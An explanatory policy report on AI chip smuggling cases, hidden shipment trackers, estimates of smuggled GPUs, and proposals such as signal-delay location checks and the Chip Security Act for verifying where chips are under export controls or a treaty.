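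An earlier case against Super Micro also involved a route through a third country, as alleged here. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, Gerut reports. The equipment went through a distributor in Dubai in six shipments between 2001 and 2003. The company paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements. According to a sentencing memo, the fines were sufficient to deter other companies from similar crimes.

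### One guilty plea and a delayed trial

Sun first pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that the court docket shows the same date. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, but that appears to be the date of a document, not of the plea.

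Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He thereby admitted helping to divert the servers, but his admission does not settle every detail in the indictment or prove the case against Liaw. Under the agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, so the trial may reveal much more about how the audits failed. EconoTimes gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027.

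The judge originally set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. In June he postponed it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for documents that might help the defence (Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). March 2027 is the latest date clearly reported for the trial, but it may have been postponed again. EconoTimes reports that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, without specifying whether that is for the trial.

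Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused men deceived it. In August 2026 it announced that, after an internal investigation, it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development and dismissed some of them (Fortune (2026)). It also said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

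### Nvidia chips relabelled as SANDKYAN

The replicas in the Super Micro case had the right labels and no working chips. In a scheme that US prosecutors in Houston described in December 2025, smugglers allegedly kept the chips but replaced the labels.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the allegations against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Middlemen and straw purchasers bought Nvidia GPUs, saying they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no export licence. The GPUs went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

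Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, with conspiring to break export controls. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed that they should be told not to mention China.

A relabelled GPU is a counterfeit made to look less valuable instead of more. The smugglers only had to fool customs officers and other officials along the way, because the customer in China could remove the SANDKYAN label or ignore it. Anyone who switched on the chip could still have read its correct identity, but customs officers don't normally install computer parts in a server to inspect them.

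In the wider investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using papers that falsely described the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

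The Department of Justice does not say how investigators discovered the network. The charges show that the authorities had stopped some of the equipment before the arrests, because Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it released. The money would have been another lead, since a small company would have trouble explaining $50 million in transfers from China.

In a separate case in Tampa, the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, the firm had never completed a property deal. A brief check of the buyer might have led a seller to ask why a real estate firm wanted AI chips.

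### Taiwan's 130 servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, over a single order of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan. Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

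According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary tried to prevent diversion by selling B300 servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to re-export them or sell them to customers in China. An order of eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection by representatives of both companies. A trading company called Flying Tiger Technology obtained approved status, declared that it would install 130 servers in Taiwan for its own use, and ordered them through one of Super Micro's distributors.

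The accused held jobs at several points along that chain. Besides the Nvidia worker, they included Flying Tiger's president, a project manager at a company that rents out data-centre space, the head of a customs-clearance firm and the head of a trading company (Focus Taiwan). The main charges are breach of trust and forging documents. A court has yet to decide whether they are guilty. The system had four safeguards, which were an approved buyer, a signed promise, an inspection and a customs declaration. If the allegations are right, these safeguards depended on the honesty of people in such jobs, who could get round all four by working together.

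The most encouraging part of the case is that officials stopped the 56 servers at the border before they left. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether that seizure started the investigation or resulted from it. Either way, it took place at a border that the Taiwanese government wanted to police, whereas chips moved between two sites inside one country don't pass through customs.

The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* reports that B300 servers have sold in China for roughly twice their American price. The potential profit explains why people take the risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that smuggled data centres are a dead end because nobody can service or update them. The article counters that a determined buyer could maintain 74 servers without official help. That seems plausible given Shenzhen's repair shops.

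### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia or AMD chips (Crouse 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, and some were as large as a smartphone. At least one of the tracked shipments dated from 2024. Investigators had used the same tactic on aircraft parts.

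A hidden tracker is much better evidence of diversion than a serial number because it belongs to the investigator and reports where the goods are without relying on the buyer's records. But a tracker in the packaging loses the goods if they are repacked. Company-1's logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original box would have stopped at the warehouse, while one inside the server might have gone on to China. Smugglers also know to look for trackers now that the practice is public.

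The reports don't link the trackers to any particular prosecution. The trackers' stated purpose was to help build cases against suspects, which suits a device that someone has to hide by hand in selected shipments. Investigators could not hide one in every server that leaves the factory and expect it to stay secret.

Secret trackers would also be a poor fit for a treaty. China would have good reason to treat an undeclared American transmitter inside one of its data centres as espionage. In July 2025 it accused Nvidia of selling chips that could secretly track their users, which Nvidia denied. Inspectors could attach trackers openly, but the owner could then remove one, leave it in the declared building and move the server elsewhere. To prevent this, the tracker would have to be part of something the chip can't work without, which is roughly the aim of proposals for chips that help to report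 their own location.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She compares their combined computing power with that of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The smuggled chips would be about 2% of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Feldgoise says that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS, a Washington think tank, have used those reports to build statistical models that estimate the total. Feldgoise says the result changes greatly depending on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains undetected.

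Three cases allow a rough estimate of how many chips were smuggled. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of hardware, Hsu exported at least $160 million worth, and in October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending another $300 million worth of servers to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, and all of this hardware went to China, these cases would account for about 74,000 chips. The total would be about 150,000 chips if they were half of all smuggling, and about 740,000 if they were a tenth.

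The estimate of 450,000 falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to support it much. The assumed price could also be wrong, and most of the $2.5 billion is still an allegation. A *Financial Times* investigation offers a partial check. It estimated that China obtained at least $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in 2025, according to a letter from two senators (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). At the same price, that is 25,000 chips in three months, or 200,000 over two years at a constant pace. A total in the hundreds of thousands therefore looks likely, but any more exact figure would be unreliable.

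A treaty would have to deal with these chips at the start. Nvidia's or Super Micro's sales records might list them in Malaysia or Singapore, and their owners in China may be reluctant to declare hardware that arrived illegally under American law. Governments could encourage owners to come forward by promising not to punish them or confiscate their chips if they declared them by a certain date. American politicians would probably dislike this because it would reward people who bought smuggled goods, but refusing on principle could leave several hundred thousand chips off the new registry.

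### When the host is a government

Smugglers fooled at least some of these auditors with stickers, replicas and false papers, even though the smugglers had many weaknesses that a state adversary would not. Sun needed to hire about 100 people, any of whom could have talked. American agents arrested him and Liaw in California, and prosecutors obtained their text messages. A government could use soldiers and a closed military site, make sure the surveillance cameras were off, and shield the organiser from arrest.

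The smugglers had to use replicas because the real servers were already in another country. A government that moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one might move them only a few hours' drive. With a week's warning, it could bring the chips back, let inspectors test as many as they liked, and then return them to the secret site. The test that would have exposed the replicas in Company-1's warehouses would not detect this, because every chip would be genuine and in its registered place on the day. Inspectors would also need to arrive at short notice and look for signs that the chips had recently moved.

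A host can also keep inspectors from examining equipment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to examine certain boxes, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion, but at the hearing he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

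Nvidia could act on an impression without establishing what was in Megaspeed's boxes, because a company can usually choose to stop supplying a customer. Treaty inspectors who got the same impression in a government's data centre would need a right to open the boxes, and the treaty would have to specify what happens if the government refuses. Cutting off new chips might put pressure on a country that imports them, but it would matter much less to one that makes its own.

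## Proposals to register and locate AI chips, and what they borrow, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who write about AI treaties have proposed registries that would list where chips should be. The US Congress, which mainly wants to stop smuggling, is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. The two efforts share some methods, but a treaty would place much heavier demands on them.

### What the treaty proposals take from older schemes

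*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden AI training or data centres. Governments could use some of them from outside, such as satellite images and customs data. Others need inspectors on site, and two depend on features built into the chips. One of those two is location tracking, which would give every chip above a certain computing power a unique identifier and a secure way to report its location.

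They cite two precedents for tracking chips. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear material, specifically its information system on the nuclear fuel cycle and its database of trafficking incidents. Neither the information system nor the database is much like a chip registry. The information system is mostly a reference work on facilities and uranium deposits, and the database depends on what governments choose to report. The agency's accounts of nuclear material would be a closer model, because each country declares what it holds and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

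The other precedent is the American drug-tracing law. The paper covers it in one sentence, borrowing the aim of identifying and tracing each package electronically, and doesn't discuss how well the law has worked. Tracing under the law stops at the pharmacy, so it offers a model for numbering chips and exchanging sales records, but not for finding a chip two years after delivery.

Their precedents for inspections fit better, because the people who designed them expected governments to cheat. The idea of a limited number of structured visits to count specific hardware comes from New START. The tamper-evident seals come from the nuclear agency, and each carries a unique identifier so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened a container or swapped its seal. Russia's security service learned to open the sealed bottles at Sochi, so a seal needs testing by people with a state's resources.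 The precedent cited for customs data is Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks buyers of American arms before and after shipment. The officer who met "Michael" in Company-1's warehouse was making a similar visit.

Wasil and colleagues describe how each method could be evaded. An owner could alter a chip's hardware, fake its location, hide equipment from inspectors or doctor the logs. They expect to cover these gaps by combining methods, so that one catches what another misses. This works against a smuggler, but less well against a government that can create the same gap in several methods.

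Wasil and colleagues also take up Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal that chips keep logs of their activity. Inspectors could then check what a chip had been used for as well as whether it was present. Chips already in use lack such features, so Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting them or phasing them out.

A draft treaty article on chip production would instead start monitoring at the factories. Monitors would follow high-bandwidth memory, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Countries in the treaty could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, which would give outsiders a reason to join. Sales of chip-making equipment would face a stricter test, because a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and leave. Its factories would keep making chips long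 after any chips it had bought were out of date.

That plan relies more on the narrow supply chain than on any precedent, though its bargain resembles nuclear trade, in which suppliers generally expect buyers to accept inspections.

### How signal delay locates a chip

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with a location check based on signal delay. The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond.

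1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.

2. The chip signs the number with its identity key and returns it.

3. The landmark checks the signature and notes the time t, in milliseconds, between sending the number and receiving the answer.

4. The signal has travelled out and back in that time, so the chip can be no more than 200 × t ÷ 2, or 100t, kilometres away.

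Suppose a registry lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. If the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, and about 17 even over a perfectly straight radio link, which carries signals at the full speed of light.

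An answer that takes 40 milliseconds shows much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow network. A fast answer can therefore rule out a distant location, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate further. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

A cheat can easily add delay but can't remove it, so a long-distance relay doesn't work against this method. With GPS, the building's owner can feed the receiver false signals. IAPS considers delay much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It also judges a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

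Variation in how long the chip takes to sign adds to the uncertainty. If signing takes between one and three milliseconds, the estimated distance is uncertain by 200 kilometres. An error of that size hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it is too large to identify the building.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware rather than by a key, which could be stolen. Their method correctly identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. This is promising, but a registry would need it to work on millions of GPUs, including ones whose owners were trying to pass them off as others.

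### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version the same month, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*).

The Act was close to becoming law on 4 December 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in November that consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Act and related bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker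 whose approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill in June, shows roughly how the Act would work, though the final wording may differ. The Commerce Department would report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and put them into effect within a year. Every advanced AI chip sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone had illegally diverted it.

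That phrase covers several different mechanisms. An auditor could periodically visit the buyer's site. A company headquartered in the United States could attest that it still controlled all its chips and could account for them. Landmark servers could check a chip's location by measuring signal delay. The Commerce Department could require different mechanisms in different regions.

The June text does not require chips to have a kill switch or to stop working outside an approved area, and it does not require any physical change to the hardware for location checks. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too heavy a burden on American companies competing with foreign ones.

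It would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip, its location and its current user, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips to provide the necessary information. This record would in effect be a registry. That would be a considerable step, because Congress has barred ATF from centralising gun dealers' records and set up no central database in its drug law.

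Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. This seems right, since building a list as chips leave the factory is much easier than reconstructing it from old invoices. But a list that omits chips in the United States would be of little use to a Chinese inspector, so a treaty would have to extend it to them.

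Rehman also objects that site audits need only be "periodic". An owner who can predict a visit can prepare for it, as nuclear and missile inspectors have long known. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to introduce the first requirements, but the version the House committee passed in March gave it a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

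The text got weaker again between March and June. The March version that Rehman quotes required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report chips that fail location checks. Under Huizenga's amendment, the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, an exporter could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding to location checks and not report it.

### What the industry says in public and in private

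The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed the Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that a rushed law could damage trust in American chips (SIA (2026)). Industry groups had earlier asked that the government's standards agency test the technology first. They pointed out that tens of millions of chips were already in circulation and that some data centres have no internet connection or only an intermittent one, so a landmark server can't reliably reach those centres.

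Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, describes Nvidia's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the Act to pass, he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

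Nvidia's actions since then support him, though. In December 2025 it announced a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a Reuters report that the tool can indicate which country a chip is in without using GPS. The tool was opt-in at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

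On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due in Congress, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records are used in audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

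The largest chip designer has made location tracking a condition for some of its customers, so it is hard to keep calling such tracking infeasible. The industry's point about scale still has some force, because Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, or about 0.5% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

A smuggler will not install the software on stolen or diverted chips, so the useful signal would be chips that never report. If Nvidia knows that a neocloud received 8,000 GPUs and only 5,000 ever report, somebody should ask about the other 3,000. Noticing the gap requires a reliable list of what each customer received, including GPUs that came through server builders and resellers, so even this tool needs a registry.

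### Five methods compared

Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, studied how the US government could check the location of exported chips. Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner in October 2026. They compared five kinds of method:

- inspectors visit the site
- owners send hardware in for inspection
- inspectors look at the site over video
- owners use inventory software
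- the chip's location is worked out from GPS, the networks it connects to, or signal delay

They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Video falls short because whoever holds the camera decides what the inspector sees.

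They compared the costs of the two qualifying methods, site visits and signal delay, by simulating more than ten million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Site visits did not beat signal delay in any scenario, probably because each additional signal costs almost nothing once the software is in place, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. Feldgoise still acknowledged serious limitations in signal delay and saw site visits as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicions.

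The researchers recommend that Commerce at first accept any method that meets all four criteria. Huizenga's text is looser because it would also accept a company's attestation that all its chips are accounted for. Only American companies, their subsidiaries and others that Commerce considers reliable could use this option, and they would have to keep secure control of the chips. That may be reasonable for a large American cloud company with a lot to lose, but the attestation would still come from the party whose chips are in question.

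### Is it enough to make smuggling harder?

Supporters of location checks don't claim the checks would stop all smuggling. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the government has no reliable way to know where chips go after export. A location check would show its few investigators where to look. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes their resources as extremely constrained. Feldgoise adds that smugglers would have to spend money to get around the checks, which should deter some of them, though nobody can know how many.

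The profit from smuggling gives an idea of how strong the deterrent would have to be. B300 servers have sold in China for roughly double their normal price. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler selling at that price would still make money after losing a third of the servers before being paid, and would break even after losing half. But a location check usually detects smuggling after the chip has reached its destination, when the smuggler may already have been paid. The main deterrent would then be the risk of arrest or of losing future supplies.

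Critics have two better arguments than infeasibility. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without moving them. This is a good reason to record who uses a chip as well as where it is, but the location is still worth recording because a GPU registered in Singapore that responds from Shenzhen is suspicious whoever uses it.

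The other argument, raised by CSIS, is about whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology if chips came with tracking built in. The worry has some basis, since Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over chip tracking in the summer of 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025)). A check that only reports a chip's location is much less threatening than one that can switch it off, which is presumably why the June text avoids kill switches. Foster plans to go further and wants a law next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

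For export controls, the supporters have the stronger case. The checks are fairly cheap, and even an imperfect lead is useful when police can follow it up. The alternative is to rely on a few officials to inspect boxes.

### When a party hosts the checks

Most of that argument is weaker under a treaty. Smugglers stop when the business no longer pays, but a government that wants a secret AI project may not care about a few hundred million dollars. Treaty inspectors would also have less power to pursue leads. American agents could arrest Sun and read his messages, but inspectors who received a suspicious signal from a Chinese or American data centre could only ask that country's government to explain it or allow a visit.

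A smuggled chip has usually crossed a border and travelled a long way, but a government can hide chips 50 kilometres from where it declared them. That distance adds only half a millisecond to the signal's round trip, which variations in signing time and ordinary network traffic could easily mask. A landmark server inside the declared building would work better, but it would sit on the premises of the government being checked and use its power and cables. Inspectors would therefore have to seal it and come back regularly to check the seal.

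Even that landmark could not detect a computer answering with copied keys, because its answers would come from the right place at the right speed. A government that makes its own chips would also write their software, and Fleet Intelligence will not help inspectors find chips that Huawei designed.

This could reverse CSET's ranking. Signal delay finds more diverted chips per dollar than site visits when the cheat is a smuggler without the keys. But it finds none if the cheat has copies of all the keys, so the money would be better spent on a visit by someone who can test the hardware. The ten million scenarios don't settle whether the ranking would reverse, because the researchers were studying export control enforcement.

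A treaty would probably have to drop the option of letting a trusted company vouch for its own chips. The US government can decide to trust Microsoft to account for its GPUs in Ireland, but China has no reason to accept that decision, and the United States would be unlikely to accept the same assurance from Huawei.

### Two hundred dummies among 10,000 chips

Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips in one data centre, but has secretly moved 200 of them and replaced them with dummies that have the right casings and serial-number stickers. Inspectors arrive at short notice, as they did under New START, and choose 150 chips at random.

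If 2% of the 10,000 chips are dummies and inspectors test a random 150 with a check that can tell a dummy from a working chip, the chance that all 150 are genuine is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If they only read stickers, they have no chance of finding one, even if they read all 10,000. The inspection of Super Micro's customer in August 2025 allegedly failed in this way.

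Most real tests would fall somewhere in between.

| Chance that one check recognises a dummy | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 150 |
| 50% | 78% | 300 |
| 10% | 26% | 1,500 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

Improving the test therefore helps as much as enlarging the sample, up to a point. Going from a 10% test to a 50% test saves inspectors 1,200 checks. For AI chips, the best test is probably a signed challenge combined with a timed calculation.

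The chance of detection also depends on how inspectors draw the sample. AI chips commonly sit eight to a server, and an inspector who has disconnected a server will want to test all eight. Testing 19 servers this way would cover 152 chips. But the country would probably have moved whole servers, so the 200 dummies would fill 25 of the 1,250 servers. The chance that 19 randomly chosen servers include at least one of those 25 is only about 32%. To get back to 95%, inspectors would need to visit about 140 servers, though they would only have to test one chip in each.

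Inspectors would also have to expect the test to reject some genuine chips, perhaps because a chip is faulty or a technician has just replaced it. If it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine chips, a visit that tested 150 of them would have a 78% chance of at least one rejection, so an honest country would look guilty on most visits. The treaty would need an agreed second test for rejected chips, and inspectors would have to keep those chips in sight until they had run it.

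A more cautious country might move only 20 chips. Inspectors would then need about 1,400 checks for a 95% chance of catching it, even with a perfect test. That may not be worth the effort, since 20 chips can't train much. Negotiators would need to agree on how large a diversion they want to detect before deciding how many chips to test.

If the same country also had 5,000 undeclared chips in a tunnel, inspectors could test all 10,000 declared chips without learning about the undeclared ones.

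### Counting what the factories make

For new chips, the best independent check is a count at the factory. Suppose a country's factories make 5 million AI chips a year and the count is accurate to within 1%. The country could hide 50,000 chips a year within that error, ten times as many as in the tunnel, or 200,000 over four years.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the most chips a factory could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would expose a factory that claimed to make 1 million chips but had equipment for 5 million. The margin of error would be far larger than 1%, because output also depends on how many hours the machines run and how many dies pass testing.

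Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed. The nuclear agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Plutonium in a tank is a liquid that has to be weighed and sampled, but chips are separate objects, so a count of them can in principle be exact.

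Deciding which dies to count is difficult. If each wafer has 60 dies, of which 45 work, the factories would need about 111,000 wafers to make 5 million chips. They could hide 50,000 chips by recording just one good die as a failure on roughly every second wafer. The share of good dies probably varies by more than that from batch to batch for innocent reasons, so the figures would not look odd.

Inspectors could make this harder by counting the failed dies. At 15 per wafer, about 1.7 million dies a year would fail. If the factory falsely recorded another 50,000 failures and removed those dies, the scrap pile would be about 3% short. A 3% gap is easier to notice than a 1% gap, provided the factory has to keep every failed die until inspectors have counted it. The factory could fill the gap with other silicon, so inspectors would also need to examine a sample of the scrap.

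If the parties decided they could not count AI chips accurately enough, they could ban new ones. Any new chip would then be a violation, as any medium-range missile was under the INF Treaty, and inspectors would only have to confirm that the production lines had stopped or were making something else. The parties would give up all the permitted work that the new chips could have done.
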